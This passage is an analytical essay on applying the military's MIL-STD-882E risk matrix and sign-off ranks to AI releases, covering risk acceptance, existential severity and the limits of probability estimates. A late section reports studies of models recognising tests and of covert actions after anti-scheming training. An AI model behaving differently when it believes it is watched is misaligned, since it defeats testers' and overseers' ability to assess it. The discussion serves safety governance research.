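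As with the supply truck, a team could lower a rating by changing the unit. If each customer ran 1,000 tasks a year, the billing risk would rate Medium per task before any fix. The risk staff would therefore have to choose the unit before anyone knew the results. This example is also unusually easy to rate, because deletions are common enough to count, while many of the worst AI hazards have no such record of incidents.

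### Every signer has a stake in the release

At the Pentagon, moving a decision up the ranks takes it away from the program manager, whose own schedule is at stake. In an AI company, the chief executive is likely to have as much riding on a launch as the team lead, and may have more because of shares and promises to investors. Escalation therefore gives the decision to someone more senior but not much more independent. Only the outside directors have less at stake in the launch, and they usually know the least about the model.

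The military worried about similar conflicts of interest. The 1993 appendix warned program managers that contractors generally benefit when hazards get into a design, because they are paid for the engineering changes that fix them. It called those change proposals "major profit centers". Contractors were expected to find and reduce hazards, while government officials decided which ones to accept. An AI company that signs off on the risks of its own models does both.

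Campos and colleagues would make the adviser independent. Their chief risk officer does not make risk decisions, so the adviser and the decision-maker do not share a conflict of interest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does not meet this standard, because the officer also approves the Risk Reports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, but its members also lead parts of the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 0% for designating people who can challenge management on risk, 0% for a central risk function and 10% for internal audit. These scores are based on published documents, so xAI may have people in such roles without saying so.

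An adviser inside the company may not be independent enough. Schuett reports that critics of the three-lines model in banks said risk staff tend to be too close to the people earning the profits and often lack the expertise to challenge them. The lack of expertise could be worse in AI, where the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it. It would help if the board, rather than the chief executive, appointed and dismissed the chief risk officer, and if the officer's pay did not depend on launches.

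With those protections, an executive could still overrule the advice, but the board, an auditor or a court could later read a record of it. I think the signer's conflict of interest is a decisive objection to copying only the ranks. It is a weaker objection to a scheme that also has independent advice, a ceiling and a permanent record, although none of these removes the conflict.

### Signatures can spread blame

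A long list of approvals can also leave everyone thinking that someone else has checked. Davies and Zhivitskaya, whom Schuett quotes, sum up this criticism of the three-lines model as "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". For years, no one signed off on the Osprey's gearbox risks, although many offices were involved.

Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility for AI risk among several executives, because doing so can dilute it. Anthropic's joint approval by two people is therefore open to question, though it has an advantage if each of them can actually block a release. A company could keep the benefit of several reviewers by having one person accept each risk while the others give written advice under their own names. If the risk staff recommended against a release that went ahead anyway, it would be clear later who had approved it.

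When one named person will take the blame, staff may hesitate to bring them bad news. Campos and colleagues warn that if managers at each level prefer to pass on good news, leaders underestimate the risk. A tiered scheme is particularly vulnerable because a hazard that staff rate too low never reaches anyone senior. Internal auditors could reduce this danger by rechecking a random sample of Low and Medium ratings, and employees need a safe way to report hazards anonymously.

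There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Schuett found no high-quality study showing that the three-lines model reduces risk, even though 75% of internal auditors familiar with the model said in a 2015 survey that their organizations followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the perceived decline may not be real, and an AI company's worst risks differ from a bank's.

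### A company has no service secretary above it

An official who accepts a High risk for the Air Force works under the Secretary of the Air Force, a civilian nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress can question both of them and cut the program's budget. An AI company's highest authority is its board, which usually answers to shareholders. Some AI companies have added a body with a different mission, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but voters have no say in who sits on it.

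A service secretary acts for a government that is responsible to the public, including the crews' families, while a company's directors have no comparable standing when the people at risk are neither its employees nor its customers. Defenders of company sign-off can fairly point out that the Pentagon has a conflict of interest too, since the same department pays for the aircraft, wants to fly it and accepts its risks. But that doesn't settle who has the right to decide.

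Campos and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that, in principle, regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures in airliners at less than one per billion flight hours. A licensing system like the one in *AI Deployment Authorisation* would go further and put the final decision on each use outside the company. Internal sign-off would still be useful under either arrangement, because a regulator needs to know who in the company vouched for the evidence.

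How much the gap matters depends on the risk. If the agent wipes a billing company's records, the customer has a contract and can sue, so an executive's signature is probably enough. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, a vote by independent directors would be better than the chief executive deciding alone, but it would still be a private decision about other people's lives. Until regulators set a limit, Campos and colleagues want developers to consult the public, publish their own tolerance and justify any major departure from the norms of other industries. Outsiders could then at least see the limit and object to it before a release.

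## Does a severity scale that stops at death or system loss cover existential outcomes?

MIL-STD-882E rates any mishap that could kill someone as Catastrophic, with no upper limit on the number of deaths, so its severity scale technically covers human extinction. But an accident that kills one driver and an event that kills everyone on Earth get the same severity rating, and only their probabilities can distinguish them.

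Here is how the standard would rate two invented hazards:

| | Kills one person | Kills 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5 in 1,000 (Occasional) | 5 in 10 million (Improbable) |
| Risk level | High | Medium |
| Who accepts it | Component acquisition executive | Program manager |
| Expected deaths | 0.005 | 4,000 |

The hazard on the right has 800,000 times as many expected deaths, but a more junior official may accept it without the user representative's concurrence. An AI company that adopted the matrix and forbade only Frequent and Probable Catastrophic mishaps would have the same problem, because a middle or upper manager could still accept a Medium risk of extinction.

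A single row for all fatal accidents is a reasonable simplification for military equipment. A truck or an aircraft can usually kill only the people in or near it, so its worst accident may be a few hundred times deadlier than its mildest fatal one. Civil aviation makes a similar simplification. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk software, complains that an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization forces users to put one or two deaths in the same category as mass casualties. With a general-purpose AI model, the worst outcome could be billions of times deadlier than the mildest fatal one.

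The version of the scale that Khlaaf and colleagues adapted for Codex doesn't help, because it broadens the categories but leaves the top row open-ended. It also lists "system loss" as Catastrophic, which makes sense for an aircraft, but losing a dangerous AI model might be the best outcome available.

### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

In the best-known critique of these tables, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Safety Risk Matrices*, the risk within one cell of a typical numerical matrix varies by a factor of 100. The Catastrophic and Improbable cell of MIL-STD-882E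 has no such limit. It includes both a 1 in 10 million chance of one death and the extinction hazard above, which is 40 billion times larger in expected deaths.

Cox's more serious finding is that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a simple grid. Suppose that severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, that the grid splits each at 0.5, and that risk is the two multiplied together. A hazard that is high on one scale and low on the other rates medium, and one that is low on both rates low. Now suppose that worse hazards are rarer, so the two numbers always add up to, say, 0.75:

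- A hazard with severity 0.65 and frequency 0.1 rates medium, and its risk is 0.065.
- A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 rates low, and its risk is 0.14.

On that line, every hazard the matrix rates medium poses less risk than every hazard it rates low. Cox called the matrix "worse than useless" in such cases because a coin toss would rank the hazards more accurately.

His condition, that severe hazards are rarer, often holds in practice because safety work concentrates on making the worst accidents unlikely. It probably also holds for an AI developer's list of hazards, which might range from buggy code to an engineered epidemic.

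Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether rating risks by severity and frequency can rank a larger risk below a smaller one, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), and the risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. But none of the real infections ranked below one with a smaller risk. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. This is weak evidence that reversals are common, and it is of little use for judging extreme outcomes because the study's top severity category also began at a single death.

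Cox also took an example from revision C of the military standard, retold in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021). One leak drips an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are arguably Frequent. The drip is Negligible in severity and rates Medium, while the spill is Marginal or Critical and rates High. But the drip loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the spill. Revision E would also rate the spill above the drip.

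The matrix may have the order right in this example, since ten pounds of fuel at once could hurt a stream more than 840 separate drips. That argument doesn't work for the extinction hazard, because few people think eight billion deaths are less than eight billion times as bad as one.

### Matrices as screening tools

Defenders of matrices mostly say that critics expect too much of them. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices direct decision-makers to the biggest risks and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Replying to Cox, he points out that Cox asked only for caution and careful explanation, and that the one table of consequences in Cox's article was a poor example. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices entirely, and want the ratings to inform decisions without determining them.

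The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using a risk matrix early in a project to sort hazards roughly, so that engineers can study the most significant ones in more detail. It also lets managers use the matrix later to decide who should review and accept each hazard. But it says that a matrix should not be the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, and that each axis must span the full range of outcomes considered possible for the system. The MIL-STD-882E severity axis fails this second condition for any system that could kill millions of people.

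The screening defense is partly right. A crude first rating does little harm if a closer look follows, and a sensible analyst who saw "human extinction" in the hazard log would look closer whatever the rating. But MIL-STD-882E also uses the rating to determine who may accept the risk, and a Medium rating doesn't require senior review. The scheme therefore relies on the matrix in the very cases where the matrix's defenders advise against relying on it.

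The Ministry also warns about "accident splitting", in which analysts divide one issue into several accidents that each appear less risky. Suppose a team identifies 100 separate ways that a model could contribute to extinction and gives each a probability of 5 in 10 million. Each would rate Medium, but their combined probability is about 5 in 100,000, which is Remote. A single entry covering all of them would therefore rate Serious, and a higher-ranking official would have to accept the risk.

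Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and simulations, which would fix the ranking problem. But a simulation needs probabilities as inputs, and probably no one has good ones for a new AI model.

### Where AI developers draw the line

Frontier AI developers have already moved the starting point of their scales well above one death. OpenAI has used three definitions:

- In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". It expressly included existential risk.
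- The OpenAI framework of 2025 sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its definition doesn't mention existential risk.
- The company's 2026 document on its legal duties has a lower bar, which covers a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI explains that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

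OpenAI's numbers may change when it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophe, and counted only harm that the AI model directly caused.

These definitions are useful for deciding which risks deserve the most attention. But each sets a single threshold, so a disaster that kills 5,000 people falls in the same category as one that kills everyone. Even when the top category starts at 1,000 deaths instead of one, the death tolls within it can differ by a factor of eight million.

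### Adding more rows

The obvious fix is to add categories above Catastrophic. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, puts the threshold for a global catastrophe somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths. Astronomers already use such categories in the Torino scale, which rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by the energy and probability of an impact. Its top three levels, which are for certain collisions, distinguish local destruction, regional devastation and a global climatic catastrophe.

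Adding severity levels to the matrix also requires adding probability levels. In the current matrix, a hazard that could kill one person becomes High risk at a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 0.001 expected deaths. The table below shows the probabilities at which larger hazards would become High if the threshold stayed at 0.001 expected deaths.

| Deaths if it happens | Probability at which the risk becomes High |
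|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |

The lowest probability level in MIL-STD-882E covers probabilities of one in a million and lower. A matrix that kept it would give the same rating to an extinction risk of 1 in 2 million and one of 1 in 100 trillion. Splitting that level into bands of a factor of ten would add seven or more columns, and no engineer could say which one an AI hazard belonged in. A table that size would also be hard to read, though labels that increase geometrically to match the scales might help. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports that such labels improved comprehension in two online experiments with 2,699 people.

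Counting deaths also misses part of what makes extinction bad. Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from one person, through a locality and the whole world, to all future generations, and severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. A fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and a genocide is local and crushing. An existential risk is crushing for all future generations because it would either end humanity early or permanently and drastically destroy its potential.

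A severity scale based on deaths would rank some existential outcomes too low, because an outcome such as a permanent global dictatorship need not kill many people. It would also understate the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone. That difference is much larger than the extra 80 million deaths, because the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild.

How much worse an existential outcome is than other catastrophic outcomes depends on how one values people who do not exist yet. Bostrom estimates that Earth could support at least 10 million billion future lives. If they count, even a one in a trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and an existential hazard would outrank almost everything else at any probability an official might plausibly assign. If only people alive today count, the loss is at most eight billion lives. An official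 filling in a hazard log shouldn't have to settle this dispute, which is a good reason to keep existential outcomes out of the ordinary matrix.

### The argument that nobody should be able to accept it

Even if the severity scale were extended to include extinction, some official could still formally accept that risk. One objection is that no official is senior enough to accept it, because extinction is irreversible.

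The Air Force tightened its landing rules for the Osprey after the fatal gearbox failure. System safety depends partly on learning from accidents in this way, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

Repetition makes the problem worse. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in their 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails for risks of ruin, because someone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. If each major AI release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction and developers made 20 such releases a year, the chance that a release would cause extinction within 25 years would be about 5%, even though each person who signed off on a release had accepted only a Remote risk.

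The Pentagon has set fixed limits on the probability of a less extreme disaster, an accidental nuclear detonation. Its 1968 criteria for nuclear weapons require that probability to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash.

Existing policy on other hazards suggests that the limit for extinction would have to be much lower. In 1999 and 2000, physicists considered whether a new particle collider on Long Island might create an exotic form of matter that could destroy the Earth. One group used astronomical evidence to put the chance below 2 in 100 million, which MIL-STD-882E would have rated a Medium risk. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in a 2004 paper, *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, that this bound alone still allowed 120 expected deaths. He calculated that a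 limit consistent with policy on radiation hazards would be about one in a million billion per year.

The objection implies giving the matrix a separate row in which every cell means "stop" unless the hazard has been eliminated. The Codex table doesn't do this; it allows a Catastrophic and Improbable risk with a management review. But a strict rule would ban a great deal, because few people can prove that a powerful new technology has no chance of contributing to extinction, and a developer of general-purpose AI can't. The collider's defenders had theoretical arguments that such a disaster was impossible. They could also point out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but AI developers have no comparable natural experiment to cite.

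### The argument that the risk must be compared with the alternatives

The main reply is that refusing to sign doesn't bring the risk to zero. Humanity already faces some chance of extinction from pandemics, nuclear war and other developers' models. If a careful company withholds its model, a careless one may release something worse. A model that could help a terrorist might also help scientists make vaccines faster. On this view, a signer should ask how much the decision changes the total risk.

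The matrix can't answer that question. Suppose that the chance of extinction over the next decade is 10 in a million if a company withholds its model:

| Decision | Chance of extinction | Matrix rating | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 10 in 1 million | Serious | None |
| Release, if the model mostly helps attackers | 12 in 1 million | Serious | 16,000 more |
| Release, if the model mostly helps defenders | 9 in 1 million | Serious | 8,000 fewer |

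Every row is Remote, so it rates Serious, although one release makes the world more dangerous and the other makes it safer. Astronomers' second scale for asteroids, the Palermo scale, avoids this problem by comparing an object's threat with the background risk from similar objects over the same period.

AI companies have adopted versions of the comparison. In 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's argument about marginal risk is similar.

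The weakness of the comparison is that every company can make it at once. Suppose five companies could each release a model that gave the public the same dangerous knowledge, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to extinction. After one release, the other four would add almost no risk. Each company that expects a rival to go first can honestly estimate its own marginal risk as near zero, so the world would face 800,000 expected deaths without anyone having accepted that risk.

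The comparison can still hold, because a company may make things worse by stopping alone, and a rule that ignored this could increase the risk it was meant to prevent. But the conclusion depends on a forecast of what rivals will do, made by people who want to release the system, so the forecast is the part that most needs outside review.

The comparison implies that an existential hazard needs a different risk acceptance form from the one used for a truck fire. The form would record the estimated risk if the company releases the model, the estimated risk if it withholds the model, and the signer's assumptions about rivals. It should also list the events that would void the acceptance, such as a rival withdrawing its model or agreeing to a joint pause.

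## Can anyone assign a probability to a hazard from a new AI system?

Developers can measure the probability of common AI failures, such as an agent deleting files it should have kept. Nobody can yet measure the probability of rare, extremely harmful outcomes, so any number given for them is some people's judgment. MIL-STD-882E rates probability with the same six letters in both cases, so the official who accepts the risk can't tell from the rating how much evidence supports it.

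### Three things a probability level can mean

The first is a measured frequency. In a 2012 conference briefing on rating risks under the new revision E, Robert Smith of Booz Allen Hamilton gave the example of the military's 20,000 mine-resistant trucks in war zones. They had rolled over 751 times since November 2007, and 21 of those accidents killed a total of 32 Americans. That is about one fatal rollover per 1,000 trucks, which is Occasional in the standard's example probability bands and makes the risk High. With two fewer fatal accidents, the probability would have been Remote and the risk Serious.

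Engineers can also get a probability from a model of how a mishap happens. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that would have to combine to cause the mishap, and calculate the overall probability from the probabilities of the parts. In Smith's example, the calculated probability of a gun firing by accident was about 1 in 10,000, and nobody had to observe 10,000 guns to get it. The result is accurate only if the tree's logic and the probabilities of the contributing events are right, and Smith lists both as challenges.

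Finally, a probability can be an expert's degree of belief. Smith describes a working group of users, designers and engineers who discuss a failure until they agree on its probability level. Their answer may be sensible, but it summarizes their opinions, and another group might reach a different one.

MIL-STD-882E lets programs base a probability on counted mishaps, modeling, or expert opinion. Its appendix defines frequency as the "actual or expected" number of mishaps over some exposure, which covers both counting and modeling. Programs without data use the standard's verbal descriptions of probability, which leave room for expert opinion. The hazard log must contain the rating, but its required entries don't include the kind of evidence behind the rating or the uncertainty.

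Revisions C and D stated that assigning a numerical probability was generally not possible early in design. According to Smith, the Pentagon later sponsored a study which found that requiring numbers could lead to wrong conclusions or a "false sense of certainty", so revision E left the numerical bands out of its mandatory text. He recommends numbers for high-consequence hazards and verbal ratings for programs with little or no failure data. The worst hazards of a new AI model fit both cases, so his recommendations conflict.

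### What a clean test record can support

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of a mishap, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a mishap is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials with no mishaps, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Osprey's clutch.

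The table shows how many clean trials it takes to support each rating of a hazard that could kill someone.

| Trials with no mishap | 95% upper bound | Probability level | Risk level if Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 577 | 5.2 in 1,000 | Occasional | High |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Just over 3 million | Just under 1 in 1 million | Improbable | Medium |

A single mishap in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the last row would then need about 4.7 million trials.

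The first row comes from Smith, who combines it with a simulation. A dangerous event occurred in 125 of 500,000 simulated runs, or 2.5 in 10,000. He multiplied that by the 577-trial bound and got 1.3 in a million, which is Remote. The result is sensitive to the number of trials. If the team had run about 750 clean trials instead of 577, the product would have been just below one in a million. A Catastrophic hazard would then have dropped from Serious to Medium, and the program manager could have accepted it, even though no one would have learned anything surprising about the weapon.

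Hegna (2019) argues in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification* that statistical testing could give software a proper risk figure. He objects that MIL-STD-882E measures hardware and software hazards in ways that cannot be compared. He would run a random sample of the program's possible operations, tolerate no errors, and convert the result into an error rate with a stated confidence. Hegna is a retired safety engineer who describes his paper as advocacy without peer review, but the basic statistics are standard. His method depends on drawing the sample at random from the conditions the software will meet in service.

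### The classic results on ultra-reliable software

Software doesn't wear out, but it still has a failure rate because its inputs vary, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A flaw is in the code from the first day but causes a failure only when an input triggers it. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and the environment that supplies its inputs.

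The two NASA researchers then asked how long it would take to demonstrate the reliability that aircraft need, which they took to be a one in a billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. That implies a mean of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing 10,000 copies around the clock would take about 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a trustworthy estimate. They write that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

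One possible shortcut is to track how a program improves as programmers test it, fix each flaw and test again, then extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on about 0.08% after they had removed six. On that trend, a flight system taking ten inputs a second would meet the one-in-a-billion target after the 23rd fix, but the remaining bugs would be so rare by then that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Developers who patch a model each time somebody gets past its safeguards follow the same cycle, and steady improvement in the early rounds is weak evidence about the last, rarest flaws.

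In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a tester starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees a system run for some period, such as a year, without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about one half. Combining test results with other evidence, including the quality of the development process, supported stronger claims than testing alone, though still far short of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

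These results don't rule out measuring failure rates for some software. Butler and Finelli found that even very low rates may be measurable in a system that has few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Copies of an AI model are also cheap, an advantage aircraft makers lacked, and a large company can easily afford three million test conversations.

Heavy use makes it hard to establish by testing that a hazard is rare enough. If a model holds 100 million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a mishap per conversation would mean 100 mishaps a day. To be 95% confident of fewer than one expected mishap over a given period, a company has to run three times as many tests as there will be conversations, all without a mishap. For one year of use, that is about 110 billion tests, which is impractical, and the calculation still assumes that the tests resemble real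 use.

### Why AI tests are a poor sample of use

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a conventional program's behavior comes mainly from its instructions, while a machine learning system's comes mainly from its data, and that the training data are only a sample of the situations the system could face. They wrote for a working group with engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other manufacturers. The group listed probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges for certification. To keep the task manageable, it considered only systems that learn from labeled examples and finish learning before they enter service.

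It is harder to assign probabilities to hazards from general-purpose models. Their developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which the group left out, and customers use them for tasks the developer never listed. Khlaaf argues that without a defined range of operating conditions, the number of applications makes the risk intractable to evaluate. In statistical terms, a random sample has to be drawn from a population, and for a new model that population is conversations that haven't happened yet.

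People also change their behavior once they have the model. Butler and Finelli assumed that the probability of failure per input stays constant, and noted that the analysis gets harder if it doesn't. Attackers change that probability by looking for inputs that cause failures. If one random prompt in a billion would expose a weakness, the risk can rise well above one in a billion once somebody finds that prompt and posts it online.

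The refusal rate per request doesn't give the probability of the mishap, because an attacker can keep trying, even without learning anything along the way. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in OpenAI's cyber test, so 8.5% got through. If an attacker had that chance on each try and the tries were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds would be 59%. The real figure might be much lower, because a company can close the attacker's account.

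Copies of a model share every flaw. Impurities occur at random in the steel of the Osprey's gears, so the gears crack one at a time, and engineers learned from the early failures that more could follow. Suppose instead that 1,000 hospitals use the same AI agent, and an odd phrase in a software vendor's update notice makes it wipe patient records. All 1,000 might get the notice on the same morning. The average number of failures per hospital could be the same as for a mechanical part, but there would be no isolated first failure to learn from.

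Shared flaws also undermine calculations that multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If a filter misses one attack in 100, and a monitor behind it misses one in 100, the two together miss one in 10,000 only if their failures are unrelated. Some systems run several separately written programs and let them vote, which relies on the same assumption, and Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could justify it by experiment at the reliability required. An AI company that uses one of its own models to monitor another has even less reason to assume independence, since a trick that fools one may well fool the other.

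### Models that recognize a test

A language model, unlike ordinary software, might respond to the fact that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which models had to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats. The experiment shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

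*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. Afterward, though, the models more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they thought they were in a test and more if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the tests, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4%.

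Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehavior became more common. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw that model voice awareness of being tested so often in early checks that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

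This evidence weakens the 3/*n* bound, though it doesn't prove that a released model has hidden a dangerous tendency from its testers. In the worst case, a model misbehaves only in situations it classifies as real use. If it mistakes one test in 100 for real use, then only 30,000 of 3 million clean trials could have exposed the problem. The upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, which moves a Catastrophic hazard from Medium to Serious risk. If the model recognizes every test, the trials provide no evidence about the tendency.

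Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying the openings of real conversations, with personal details removed, and letting the new model continue them. This should help with everyday failures, but less with the rarest hazards, because few real conversations include a chance to cause a disaster.

### The case for estimating anyway

A company that declines to estimate a probability still has to decide whether to release the model, and releasing it implies that somebody thought the risk small enough. If the company states a number, other people can at least dispute it. Even Khlaaf, who objects to treating software failures like random hardware failures, rates biased output from a language model as Occasional. Her range for that level, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, is ten times as wide as the one in the standard's appendix.

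For decades, the nuclear industry has had to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. It uses probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each step from whatever evidence exists, and combines the estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a version for AI. Assessors start from what the system can do, what it knows and what it can access, trace paths from there to harm, and write down their reasons for each rating.

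The same approach works for misuse. Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Their method has four main steps:

1. Describe an attack without AI and divide it into stages.
2. Estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does.
3. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score on hacking tests. The study used human experts, who revised their answers after seeing one another's, and also language models playing the part of experts.
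4. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws many random values from each range, so that the result is also a range.

Each piece is easier to check than the whole. Police and insurers have data on how many attacks occur, and a developer can measure a model's score. The third step is the weakest, because the experts are guessing how a test score translates into success against a real victim.

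The uncertainty also grows with the number of quantities multiplied together. Suppose an estimate is the product of five quantities, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are unrelated, the product could be off by a factor of about 12 in either direction. If the errors are all in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 243.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) used expert opinion more directly. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They estimated the yearly chance that human activity would start an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory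 troubleshooting.

| Situation | Median expert's yearly probability | Level in the example bands |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | Occasional |
| AI reaches the specified abilities | 1.5% | Probable |
| Same, with strict safeguards on models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% | Occasional |

All three rows are High in the military's matrix, so the rating stays the same when the probability rises fivefold, and it would stay the same if safeguards reversed most of that increase. Expected deaths do change. The extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more a year, and with the safeguards the increase would be at least 100.

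The estimates cover the whole world, so a company would still have to work out its own model's share. They are also opinions about events with almost no track record, and the experts did badly on the one early check of their judgment. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but later testing indicated that a model had already done so by April 2025. That error was about when an ability would arrive, not the chance of an epidemic, but anyone using the survey should expect the experts to be wrong about other things too.

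### Are the bands coarse enough?

Another of the institute's projects, a 2022 tournament, gives a sense of how far informed people disagree. It asked participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and had them debate the question for months, with rewards for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, and the debate did little to close the gap.

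The eightfold disagreement wouldn't change who signs off on the risk. Over the whole period, 3% is Probable and 0.38% is Occasional, and a Catastrophic hazard is rated High at both levels. Spread evenly over 78 years, the two figures become about 4 in 10,000 and 5 in 100,000 per year. Both are Remote, so the hazard is rated Serious.

The unit used to measure probability changes who must sign for the risk, as it did for the truck fire and the Osprey's gearbox. Revision D's probability bands applied to a single item, not the fleet, as McAllister and Turner point out, but revision E leaves the choice open. For AI, fixing the unit in advance by rule would prevent more mistakes than asking experts for more precise probabilities.

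The bands therefore tolerate errors of about a factor of ten reasonably well, particularly in the wide Remote level. They can't handle a range as wide as the one in this invented example. A company asks its experts to estimate the chance that its new model will help somebody carry out a fatal attack on a water system next year. Their answers fall into three equal groups, at 4 in 100 million, 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 100. The last column uses the illustrative company scheme described earlier, under which no one may accept a Catastrophic risk that is Probable or Frequent.

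| Figure the company uses | Probability | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4 in 100 million | Medium | Executive in charge of product or research |
| Middle | 4 in 100,000 | Serious | Chief executive |
| Average | 1.3 in 100 | High | Nobody |
| Highest | 4 in 100 | High | Nobody |

Depending on which probability figure is used, the same evidence could lead to a product executive making the decision or to the release being prohibited. MIL-STD-882E doesn't specify which figure to use. A team under deadline pressure will be tempted to choose the middle one, which looks moderate.

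For a single decision, the average of the three answers is the best choice in principle, because it is the probability someone should assign to the attack if they are equally confident in each answer. The highest answer supplies nearly all of that average, so it makes almost no difference whether the lowest group said 4 in 100 million or 4 in 100 billion. The decision depends on how seriously to take the most worried third, so the company should focus on their reasons.

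One extreme guess can also control the average. An expert could block any release by naming a high enough number, and a manager could clear the release by leaving that expert out of the survey. A company would have to choose the experts and the method of combining their answers before it saw the results, and someone outside the product team should make those choices.

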